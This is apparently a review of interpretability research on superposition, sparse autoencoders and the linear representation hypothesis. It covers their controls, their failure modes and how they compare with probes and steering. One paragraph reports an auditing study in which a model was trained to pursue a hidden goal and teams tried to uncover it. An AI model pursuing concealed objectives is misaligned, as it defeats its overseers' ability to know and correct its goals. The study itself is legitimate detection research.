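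Small overlaps add up when many features are active. If k features are active and each overlaps with a probe by up to μ, the total interference can reach kμ. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most k of m features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough for linear probes to recover every feature, and that no arrangement can do much better. If the decoder can be any algorithm, a number proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each linear probe does not bring the number of dimensions down to that level.

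If features are either 0 or 1, a probe can separate the two values as long as the interference stays below 0.5. With the random vectors above, about 22,000 dimensions are enough for a million features, any ten of which may be active at once. A billion features would need only 33,000 dimensions, but a million features with 20 active would need 88,000. Adding many rare features therefore takes far fewer extra dimensions than letting more features be active at once.

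These figures guarantee success even for the worst possible combination of features, but in practice positive and negative overlaps would partly cancel. Ten active features along random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically cause interference of about √(10/4,096) ≈ 0.05, so a network that can tolerate occasional errors needs far fewer dimensions.

People often summarise the results as showing that a layer can store exponentially many features, but this assumes that k stays fixed as m grows. If every feature has the same fixed chance of being active, adding features also increases the number active at once. Elhage and colleagues calculate that the number of features can then grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, with a larger multiple for rarer features.

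Like Elhage and colleagues, Garg and colleagues assume that activations are sums of feature directions. Their theorems answer the objection that a layer has too few dimensions for so many directions. Experiments still have to test whether real layers are organised this way.

### Finding directions that overlap

Superposition would complicate several methods that treat concepts one at a time. Elhage and colleagues warn that because unrelated features can have positive dot products, an input may look similar to known examples of deception, for instance, without involving deception.

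Removing a direction also damages other features. If we remove the direction of feature 1 from the pentagon, only one dimension is left for the other four. Features 2 and 3 then point the same way, and feature 3 at full strength looks exactly like feature 2 at strength 0.62. An experiment that removes one concept's direction and measures what the network can no longer do may therefore measure the loss of several concepts.

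For the same reason, researchers can't find the features by identifying one direction, removing it and looking for the next. Elhage and colleagues suggested, as one alternative, looking for all the directions at once with sparse coding, the method Arora and Goh had used. They expected this to be a major engineering challenge for large language models, because the dictionary might need a thousand times as many atoms as the layer has neurons, or more.

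## Sparse dictionaries

Since 2022, researchers have applied sparse coding to language models on a large scale, usually with small networks called sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Sparse coding and some of its controls are older than word2vec.

### Learning a dictionary

A sparse dictionary approximates each activation vector x by a weighted sum of its atoms d₁, …, d_K:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_K d_K

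The vector b is the same for every input, and most of the weights z are zero for any one input. There are usually many more atoms than x has entries. Both the atoms and the weights come from the activations alone. With x′ for the right-hand side, training minimises

|x − x′|² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_K|)

over many activation vectors. The first term measures the error, and the second is a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. The atoms must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the atoms and shrinking the weights. Some versions drop the penalty and allow at most k non-zero weights.

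Suppose the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), b is zero, and x is (0.6, 0.8). We can write x exactly as 0.6 times the first atom plus 0.8 times the second, at a penalty of 1.4λ. We can also write it as the third atom alone, at a penalty of λ, so this is the better solution. The penalty also lowers the best weight for the third atom alone from 1 to 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the dictionary understates the feature's strength by a tenth.

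Older methods search for the best weights separately for each x. An SAE computes them in one step with an encoder,

z = ReLU(Wx + c),

and its decoder then adds up the atoms. In the example, let the rows of W be (5, 0), (0, 5) and (3, 4), and let every entry of c be −4. For x = (0.6, 0.8), the sums before the ReLU are −1, 0 and 1, so z is (0, 0, 1), which is correct. This encoder also recovers each of the other two atoms at strength 1. But at half strength it returns only zeros, the same kind of error as in the pentagon of the toy model.

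In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) saw an advantage in the sparse autoencoder's simple encoder, which computes each feature with only a weighted sum and a simple function. The network's own layers are limited in the same way, so a more powerful search might recover features that the network itself can't access.

An SAE learns two vectors for each feature. The feature's encoder row is a probe that reads it, and its atom is what the feature adds to the activations. The two vectors are parallel in this example but need not be, so "the direction" of an SAE feature can refer to either one.

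### From photographs to sentences

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field used sparse coding to explain why cells in the brain's primary visual cortex respond to edges at particular places and angles. They learned 192 atoms from 16-by-16-pixel patches of ten photographs of natural scenes. Most atoms were small stripes with a particular position, angle and width, much like the patterns the cells respond to. Principal component analysis, by contrast, gave patterns that spread across the whole patch.

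They also ran two controls. First, they made artificial images out of known parts, some of which overlapped, and checked that the algorithm recovered the parts. Second, they compared the trained atoms with random ones. The weights on the trained atoms were more sharply peaked around zero, with a kurtosis of 20 against 7, but the weights on the random atoms were peaked too, because the penalty produces some sparsity with any dictionary. Sparse weights are therefore weak evidence that the data have a sparse structure.

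A year later, the same two researchers studied dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997). Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues applied the idea to word embeddings in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), citing the 1997 paper as a source. For example, they rewrote 300-number GloVe vectors as weighted sums of 3,000 atoms.

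Faruqui and colleagues measured interpretability with a word intrusion test. A judge sees five words, four of which score highest on one coordinate, and has to find the fifth, the intruder. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". Judges were right 57 per cent of the time with the original coordinates and 71 per cent with the sparse ones, while guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The sparse vectors also scored 4.2 points higher on average in tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a text. In a later test, reported in *Word Equations* (2020), people found the intruder 77 per cent of the time with vectors from Faruqui's method.

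The original coordinates are an easy baseline to beat, because skip-gram training gives little reason for any one coordinate to have a meaning. Beating them is close to beating random directions. About 91 per cent of the entries in the sparse GloVe vectors were zero, but that still left about 270 non-zero weights to describe 300 numbers, so a good reconstruction is only weak evidence that a word is a sum of a few meanings.

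*SPINE* (2017) replaced the search for weights with an autoencoder, which it also tested by word intrusion. Sparse autoencoders were therefore used on word embeddings well before they became popular for language models.

Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018) extended this work to whole sentences in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, citing Faruqui's work, Arora's atoms of discourse and Goh's experiment with faces and captions. Their network compressed each sentence into 500 numbers, and they learned 2,000 atoms from these representations. They then took the ten sentences with the largest weights on an atom and measured how similar their meanings were. Values closer to zero mean greater similarity.

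| Sentences compared | Image captions | Film dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | −3.12 | −2.06 |
| Top ten for an original coordinate | −3.00 | −1.85 |
| Top ten for an atom (15 atoms per sentence) | −2.86 | −1.88 |
| Random ten among those using an atom | −3.06 | −1.98 |

The atoms were more coherent than the original coordinates for captions, but not for film dialogue. Beyond the top ten sentences for each atom, those that shared an atom were only slightly more alike than random ones. *Network Dissection* had found the same weakness in the rotated coordinates of an image classifier. The sparse codes also lost information. Trifonov and colleagues report that accuracy at recognising types of question fell from 77.6 to 70.2 per cent. Imposing sparsity during training did better on both measures, but it changes the network instead of explaining an existing one.

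Yun, Chen and colleagues then applied sparse coding to a transformer in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021). They learned one dictionary for the activation vectors of all its layers, and took their hypothesis from Arora's work on word senses. The paper is connected to the earlier work on photographs by citations and by a shared author, Bruno Olshausen. Its evidence came mainly from inspecting the texts that activate each atom.

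### Sparse autoencoders in language models

The theory of superposition suggested that this method might also recover the overlapping features in a network. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), Sharkey, Braun and Millidge first tested this on artificial data with known features, as Olshausen and Field had done, and showed that a sparse autoencoder could recover them.

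Sharkey also worked on *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, which studied small models from the open Pythia family. In an early test on Pythia-70M, the dictionary had 2,048 atoms for a layer of 2,048 neurons. One language model described each feature based on texts that activated it. A second model used the description to predict the feature's activations on other texts, and the feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. The SAE's features scored higher than single neurons, random directions and principal components. Giving neurons and random directions a threshold like the SAE's did not noticeably close the gap.

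In the residual stream, however, the SAE's features did no better than single coordinates on the same score, which mixed strongly activating texts with random ones. The features did better when each kind of text was scored separately. Mixing them favoured coordinates whose activation stayed high throughout a text, even if the description could not predict which words activated them.

To get causal evidence, Cunningham and colleagues used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They could locate what determined the answer more precisely by changing selected features than by using other decompositions, such as principal components.

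#### A one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, had also tried to train networks without superposition, and found that individual neurons could still have several meanings. To explain this, they describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that occur one at a time. Each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the model must guess among three tokens whenever the neuron is off, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it responds to the first two, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The model therefore predicts better when its neuron has two meanings, even without superposition.

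"Towards Monosemanticity" describes sparse autoencoders trained on 8 billion activation vectors from a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features, and most of the analysis concerned one with 4,096. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 98 per cent when the feature was strongly active and 25 per cent when it was barely active. No single neuron picked out Arabic script in the way this feature did.

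The SAE learned only from the activations, so a feature's effect on the model's output was an independent test. Setting the Arabic feature to zero made Arabic tokens less likely in Arabic text. Fixing it at its highest observed value made the model produce Arabic script after a list of numbers. The most similar feature in a second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a correlation of 0.91 with the Arabic feature.

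Bricken and colleagues chose such features because they are easy to check. To assess typical features, one team member rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw texts from the whole range of activation so that he wouldn't judge by the top examples alone. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis. In another test, a language model used descriptions of features and neurons to predict which tokens each one makes more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, while guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

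Bricken's evidence includes the blind rating, a successor to the word intrusion tests of the previous decade, and tests of causal effects that go beyond anything done with word vectors. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) understates this evidence by listing it as qualitative, in contrast to word intrusion.

But Bricken and colleagues used a one-layer transformer, where features affect next-token scores almost linearly. They acknowledge that this makes linear features more likely than in deeper models, and cite Cunningham's results as a reason to expect them elsewhere.

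#### The Golden Gate Bridge

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. The dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million atoms. On average, fewer than 300 atoms were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65 per cent of the atoms never became active.

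One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on activations from text. To measure how specific such features were, Templeton and colleagues had another model rate how well each activating text matched the feature's description. They also fixed the bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value. With the feature fixed there, the model replied that it was the bridge when asked about its physical form. For a day, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of the model altered this way.

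The photographs are good evidence that the atom represents more than a set of words. The edit shows that the atom has the expected effect, but at a strength far outside the range the model produces by itself. It also does not show whether a simpler vector, such as the mean difference between texts about the bridge and other texts, would have worked as well.

The dictionary was also incomplete. Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although the model could list all of them. A missing feature is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the corresponding concept.

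### What the method assumes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes activations as sparse sums of directions because its equation can only produce such sums. It returns directions for any set of vectors, and they can look meaningful even if the activations have a different structure.

Suppose a layer stores the date as a point on a circle, with the year running once around it. The date is continuous and has no separate features. A dictionary with 12 atoms is trained to represent these vectors, using only one atom for each. If all dates are equally common, the best atoms are evenly spaced, and every date is within 15 degrees of one of them. A single atom accounts for about 98 per cent of a vector's squared length on average. Each atom responds to about a month of dates, so a rater might well call one "early spring" and another "midsummer". But a second training run could rotate all the atoms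 by 10 degrees without increasing the error, and a dictionary of 24 atoms would split each "month" in two.

Real dictionaries divide features as they grow. In one of Bricken's larger dictionaries, more than a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, had one feature in a dictionary of 512 atoms and three in a dictionary of 4,096. One of the three is specific to base64 that encodes ordinary text, as Bricken reports in his doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025). That division reflects a real difference in the input, but there is no obvious size at which a dictionary contains the network's own units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, found that atoms can also be sums of other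 atoms. An atom for Einstein broke down into atoms for scientists, Germany and famous people.

Sparsity can also produce the wrong atoms even when the activations are sums of features. Suppose every word beginning with S adds a vector s to the activations, and the word "short" also adds t. Let s and t have length 1 and be at right angles. With s and t as atoms, "short" needs a weight of 1 on each, for a penalty of 2λ. If we replace t with an atom of length 1 along s + t, "short" needs only a single weight of √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly, but in the one with the lower penalty, the atom s responds to every word beginning with S except "short".

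In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found this pattern and called it feature absorption. They studied the first letters of words because the right answer is known for every token. Atoms that seemed to detect a letter failed to activate on particular words starting with it, because a more specific atom had taken over the letter's direction for those words. They tested hundreds of SAEs and concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity is not enough to prevent absorption. Looking at the texts that activate an atom will not reveal the problem, because the missed words are in texts that do not activate it.

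Some of the assumptions can be tested without a dictionary. Klindt and colleagues compared an image network's activation vectors for a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. Across ten such examples, the sum of the vectors for the two single-object pictures was closer to the vector for the combined picture than the two were to each other. They found no significant difference when they made the same comparison on raw pixels.

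This baseline is too easy to beat. Suppose the activation vectors for the two single objects are c + u and c + v, and the vector for the picture of both is c + w, where c is common to all images and c, u, v and w have length 1 and are at right angles. The picture of both objects then shares only c with the other two. The first two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, but their sum has a cosine similarity of 2/√12 ≈ 0.58 with the third, because adding them strengthens c. The raw pixels are only a partial control, since they may have a smaller common part. A better baseline would be the sum of the vectors for two unrelated pictures.

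### Older controls return

Several studies in 2025 compared SAEs with simple alternatives. Most of the comparisons had precedents in earlier work on words, images or probes.

#### Untrained networks

Researchers had long known that probes can give good results even on untrained layers. Bricken and colleagues ran a similar control by shuffling the weights of their transformer and training an SAE on its activations. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "span", and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. But they judged these features by inspection and did not rate them blind.

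Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied automated scores to the same question in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, the SAEs for the original and random models had similar interpretability scores and similar results on standard measures of SAE quality.

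The two studies are compatible. A feature that responds only to "span" is very easy to describe, so it gets a high score, but it may indicate only which word the network received. Heap and colleagues' result shows that a high average score can't distinguish features a model has learned from ones already present in its input, not that features from trained models are meaningless. Tests of a feature's effect on the output can do better, because a network with random weights makes no sensible predictions for the feature to influence.

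#### Different random starts

Much of the early work on SAEs examined the atoms of a single training run, whereas TCAV had repeated its procedure hundreds of times with new random photographs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations from different random starting weights. When they trained SAEs with 131,000 atoms on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only about 30 per cent of their atoms.

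Bricken and colleagues had found closely matching features even in two different transformers, but they matched selected features by when they were active and used an SAE with a penalty on the weights. Paulo and Belrose found that such SAEs are more stable than newer ones that limit the number of active atoms. They conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of the features a model uses. An unstable atom may still be useful, as the dates on the circle suggest, but a claim that a model has exactly that feature is justified only if a second training run also finds it.

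#### Comparison with ordinary probes

Faruqui's and Trifonov's teams had tested whether sparse vectors were useful for other tasks, with opposite results. The main SAE papers of 2023 and 2024 concentrated on interpretability. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) returned to the question of usefulness in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 text datasets with yes-or-no labels and trained classifiers either on a few selected SAE features or directly on the activations. They included conditions in which SAEs might be expected to help: few training examples, classes of unequal size, wrong labels, or test texts that differed in kind from the training texts.

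SAE features performed best on some individual datasets. But when the researchers used held-out examples to choose the best method for each dataset, adding SAEs to the available methods gave no consistent improvement. SAEs could also expose spurious correlations and faulty labels, but the team found that simpler methods could too. So SAEs add little to the reading claim for concepts that already have labels.

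#### Comparison with mean differences

*AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tested steering in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. A language model judged whether each steered answer contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The combined score, from 0 to 2, averaged about 0.89 for asking for the concept in the prompt, 0.24 for adding a mean difference and 0.17 for adding an SAE atom. Mean differences were also much better than SAE atoms at detecting concepts.

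The comparison favours mean differences in one respect, because they were computed from labelled texts, while the SAEs used no labels. But the concepts came from descriptions of SAE features, so each was supposed to have a matching atom. Mean differences had long been used in image editing and steering, which made them the obvious baseline, and the first claims that SAE features are good for control should have included a comparison with them.

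Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offered an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. Researchers usually name an atom after the texts that activate it, but some atoms detect a concept yet have little effect on the matching words in the output. Discarding these atoms improved steering by a factor of two to three and made SAEs competitive with methods that use labels.

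### Finding concepts nobody has named

The most common defence of SAEs accepts many of these results. *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs are better suited to finding new concepts than to acting on known ones. This fits the evidence, since the comparisons of probing and steering both started from a list of concepts. Researchers must choose a concept before they can train a probe or compute a mean difference for it.

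Discovery is harder to test, because there is no list of right answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model to pursue a hidden goal and asking four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using SAEs among other methods. Those three could also search the training data, but the fourth could not, so the result does not show how much the SAEs contributed. A more direct test would give two groups the same material and let only one use SAEs.

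Research groups drew different conclusions from the evidence. In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give SAEs lower priority, after ordinary probes outperformed them at recognising harmful requests. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) argue for a sparse network that predicts a layer's output from its input, instead of reconstructing a single activation vector. Its features therefore describe what the layer computes, although it still approximates the output as a sparse sum of directions. Other researchers are still trying to fix SAEs, as in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026).

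## The linear representation hypothesis as one name for several claims

Sparse autoencoders, steering vectors and linear probes all depend on some version of the idea that directions describe a network's activations well. Since about 2023, researchers have often justified that idea by citing the linear representation hypothesis. The shared name makes it easy to treat evidence for one method as evidence for the others, although the methods depend on different claims.

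### How the name spread

Using Google Scholar, Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers containing the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Three much earlier papers had used the phrase, or something close to it, for unrelated ideas, such as a 1976 proposal that people picture numbers along an imaginary line. The rise followed "Toy Models of Superposition", which Lee and colleagues credit with popularising the phrase. Much of the work on word vectors and probes never used the phrase, so the counts don't measure how far the idea itself had spread.

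Lee and colleagues also sorted papers by how they use the hypothesis. They list 38 papers that assume it to justify a linear tool, 11 that offer supporting examples and 6 that offer counterexamples, with some papers in more than one list. The 38 include the studies of the Golden Gate Bridge feature and of feature absorption. Observations in these papers can be sound even if the assumption is wrong, but researchers who never try a non-linear method can't know whether one would have worked better.

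*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods for reading and editing activations, presents the hypothesis as the theory of why these methods work and cites supporting results from language and vision. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) similarly write in a single sentence that researchers have observed linear representations in word embeddings and language models. That sentence cites both the 2013 study of offsets, which is evidence for a comparison claim, and the Othello study, which used probes and is evidence for a reading claim.

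### What the name stands for

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes two properties. A representation is decomposable if we can describe it in terms of features whose meanings don't depend on the values of other features. It is linear if each feature i has a direction Wᵢ, and features with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on appear together as

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

A representation can be decomposable without being linear. An example is a code that stores one number in the first decimal place and another in the places after it.

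Chris Olah, who co-wrote that paper, returned to the definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* in July 2024. He traces his group's intuition to the "famous word embedding results, and even further" back, giving king − man + woman = queen as the example, and says that their work on superposition built heavily on it. This is direct testimony that the idea came partly from word embeddings. But he is describing an intuition, not arguing that large language models share whatever property produces the offsets between word vectors.

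Olah also says that the 2022 definition mixed up the claim that every feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features are linear in the mathematical sense. He calls features linear in this sense if their vectors add up when they occur together, and if a feature's vector gets longer without changing direction as the feature becomes more intense. He now uses "linear" only for this second claim, which allows a feature to occupy a plane or a larger space. If the days of the week lie on a circle, for example, each day has its own ray from the centre. Moving along a ray changes how strongly the day is present, while moving around the circle changes which day it is.

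Olah thinks most interpretability work could adapt easily to features with several dimensions. But if addition or scaling failed, researchers would have to rethink basic questions, such as how to interpret a network's weights. He considered adding a third requirement, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity with little noise, but was unsure whether it belonged in the definition. He does not expect any of these definitions to be final.

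Lewis Smith (2024) drew another distinction, between the strong hypothesis that networks represent *all* the features they use as directions and the weak hypothesis that they represent *some* features this way. Lee and colleagues adopt this distinction. Park and colleagues instead distinguished the subspace, measurement and intervention notions, which correspond to comparison, reading and writing. The table compares these versions.

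| Version | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Every feature a network uses is a direction | One feature that the network uses in another form |
| Weak | Some features are directions | A network in which no feature is a direction |
| Subspace | For all pairs that differ only in the concept, the differences point along the same vector | Differences that agree no better than those of random pairs |
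| Measurement | A linear function of the activations gives the odds that the concept is present | A linear probe that fails on new inputs |
| Intervention | Adding a vector changes the concept and leaves unrelated concepts alone | An output that stays the same, or in which other concepts also change |

Lee and colleagues complain that nobody can refute the weak version, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some" features it covers. Read literally, the weak version is also too easy to confirm, since one good example proves it for that network. A researcher who cites the hypothesis to justify a new probe needs a reason to expect a direction for a different feature, and one example gives little reason to expect that.

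### From pairs of words to an inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch worked out when the subspace, measurement and intervention notions agree. They first presented the work at a 2023 workshop, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*. Their theory concerns the last step of a language model, which uses two kinds of vectors. One is the final activation vector λ(x) for a text x, and the other is a fixed vector γ(y) for each possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to

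exp(λ(x) · γ(y)).

This has the same form as the skip-gram model, except that the vector represents a whole text instead of a single word. The theory of word embeddings therefore applies most directly to this part of a language model.

The log odds of "queen" against "king" are λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king)). If the differences for all male–female pairs point along one vector g, then g is also a linear probe for the gender of the next word, so in this layer the claim about differences between output words implies the claim about probes.

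Writing requires a vector l that we can add to λ(x) to make female words more likely without affecting other concepts. Here, "other concepts" means only those that can vary independently of gender, which Park and colleagues call causally separable from it. Language is one, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of gender and language. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not causally separable, because a word can't undergo both changes at once. The vector l must have a positive dot product with g and be at right angles to the counterpart of g for every concept causally separable from gender.

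Suppose that making a word female adds (1, 0) to its vector, and that capitalising it adds (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to λ(x) raises the log odds of "queen" against "king" by 1, but it also raises the log odds of "King" against "king" by 1. Adding (1, −1) instead still raises the log odds of "queen" by 1 but leaves those of "King" unchanged. So l is (1, −1), although g is (1, 0).

To find l without listing every other concept, Park and colleagues replaced the ordinary dot product between word vectors. Training does not fix the angles between these vectors. If we multiply every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the transpose of A's inverse, the angles change but all the predictions stay the same. Park and colleagues therefore chose an inner product, a rule for measuring angles and lengths, under which causally separable concepts are at right angles by definition. They call it a causal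 inner product. They assumed that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its values for two such concepts are uncorrelated. One causal inner product of u and v is then

uᵀΣ⁻¹v,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors γ. The vector to add is l = Σ⁻¹g. In the example, if the vocabulary contains equally many words of all four kinds, Σ⁻¹ turns (1, 0) into a multiple of (1, −1), as it should. Other inner products also meet the requirements, and Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing among them, so they used the simplest.

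### Word pairs in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. They took 22 from BATS, a broad test of word analogies, and added four pairs of languages and the contrast between common and rare words. For each concept, they averaged the differences of all word pairs except one, and measured how closely the remaining difference aligned with that average. They compared this with the alignment of differences between 100,000 random pairs of words. The real pairs aligned much better than the random ones for every concept except the relation of a thing to its part.

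This test clearly came from word embedding research, reusing a dataset from that work with better controls than the original offset test. It also gave new evidence for comparison in a large language model, but only for the vectors of output words.

The same vectors worked as probes. The vector from French to Spanish separated random passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the vector from male to female did not separate them. To change the model's output, Park and colleagues added increasing multiples of l for gender to the final activation vector for "Long live the". The most likely next word changed from "king" to "Queen" and then to "queen", and "king" eventually dropped out of the top five. For other prompts, adding l raised the odds of "queen" relative to "king" without changing the odds of "King" relative to "king".

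This intervention was almost guaranteed to succeed. No layer comes after λ(x), so adding αl changes the log odds by exactly α times the dot product of l and γ(queen) − γ(king). Once the word differences share a direction, the result follows from this formula. The experiment therefore does not show that the model uses l in any earlier computation, and Park and colleagues leave the intermediate layers to later work.

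Lee and colleagues make this limitation their main objection. Other papers cite the theory to justify probes and steering vectors in the middle of a network, which it does not cover. Experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle. One study of refusal, sycophancy and other behaviours found that probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. Jiang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for linear structure, based on how models turn dot products into probabilities and on the loss that training minimises, but their theory also covers only the last layer. Nobody has explained why the middle layers often look more linear than the last layer, where theory predicts linear structure.

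Another objection is that nearly right angles between concepts are weak evidence that a model has separated them. Under the causal inner product, most pairs of concepts in LLaMA-2 were nearly at right angles, as the theory predicts for causally separable ones. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues reply in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that such patterns occur practically everywhere, even where they should not. In 4,096 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016, which is nearly a right angle. Using Σ⁻¹ also evens out the spread of the word vectors, which brings unrelated vectors closer to right angles if they previously shared a large component.

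Some related concepts were not at right angles, but this too follows partly from the arithmetic. Suppose the average French, German and Spanish word vectors are equally long and at right angles to one another. The vectors from French to German and from French to Spanish then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, only because both subtract the French average. A better baseline would use random groups of words with the same overlaps.

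The method also covers few concepts. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out that it needs pairs of single tokens that differ in the concept. No such pairs exist for truthfulness, and a pair may differ in more than one concept. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but they are also different chess pieces. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal, and tested more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3. The objection about angles in high dimensions also applies to this work.

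### Relations inside language models

The strongest case for continuity with word vectors comes from relations such as country and capital, which the early analogy tests also used. Merullo and colleagues (2023) reported that language models sometimes solve tasks involving such relations with a simple vector addition in their hidden layers. Park and colleagues cite this work as evidence that language models have structure like that in word embeddings and that they can be steered.

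Hernandez and colleagues (2023) tested a more general form of the idea. They asked whether a single matrix W and vector b could turn a hidden vector for the subject of a fact into the final vector for its object:

h(object) ≈ W h(subject) + b.

For capitals, the subject could be "France" and the object "Paris". The offset method is the special case in which W leaves every vector unchanged and only b is added. A general W can represent relations that no offset can. A single offset can't take both Dallas and Houston to Texas, because the two cities have different vectors, but W can remove the difference between them. Such a W can't be inverted to recover the right city from the state. This flexibility also makes the claim weaker, because a matrix has millions of adjustable numbers, and researchers need to test it on facts they did not use to estimate it.

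As Lee and colleagues report, Hernandez and colleagues found that such a map captures the relation between countries and capitals well, but not the relation between companies and their chief executives, although the models had learned both. A model can therefore learn facts about a relation without representing that relation linearly, at least in this sense.

Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied two open language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, and found that linear maps tend to work when a relation's subjects and objects often occur together in the training text, and tend to fail when they rarely do. The vectors in word2vec also depend on which words occur together, so a shared cause in the training text could make the older results on word embeddings relevant to the newer ones on the hidden layers of language models.

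The link is still incomplete. In the theory of word embeddings, the offset from "France" to "Paris" matches the one from "Japan" to "Tokyo" because the words in each pair differ in similar ways in how often they occur with *other* words. Korchinski and colleagues' model shows that this can happen even if "France" and "Paris" never occur together. The finding about GPT-J and OLMo concerns how often such pairs do occur together, so it may have a different cause. Lee and colleagues note that researchers have not established whether frequency causes the linear structure or only accompanies it. Training two models on texts that differ only in how often the pairs occur together would be one way to test this.

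### Circles and onions

Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. Whether this counts against the hypothesis depends on which version is meant. If the seven days are spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1, neighbours are about 51 degrees apart. A linear probe along the direction of Tuesday then gives 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and less for the other days. A threshold of 0.8 therefore separates Tuesday from the other days, and the same method works for each of them.

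The step from one day to the next, however, is a rotation by 51 degrees, which a matrix W can express but a shared offset can't. For example, adding the difference Tuesday − Monday to Friday gives a point closest to Thursday rather than Saturday. The circle therefore supports the reading claim for each day but refutes the comparison claim for the step between days. It also contradicts the strong hypothesis if features must be one-dimensional, but it can fit Olah's revised definition.

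Under Olah's definition, the circle's vectors must still add to those of other features, and the whole circle must shrink towards a common point as the feature becomes less intense. He suggests that if a model represented "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would be evidence for one continuous feature rather than seven features that happen to share a plane.

Other reported shapes include a spiral for the numbers in two-digit sums. Csordás and colleagues (2024) described a more serious departure in GRUs, a type of recurrent network. GRUs can represent a token's position in concentric layers, like those of an onion, so a vector's length carries information that its direction does not.

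A one-dimensional example shows why a linear probe can fail on such a code. Let a and b each be 1 or −1, and let the network store x = a + 0.1b.

| a | b | x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.1 |

The sign of x gives a, but no single threshold on x gives b, because the values of x for b = 1 and b = −1 alternate along the line. A non-linear reader could recover b by first computing a, subtracting its contribution from x, and taking the sign of what is left.

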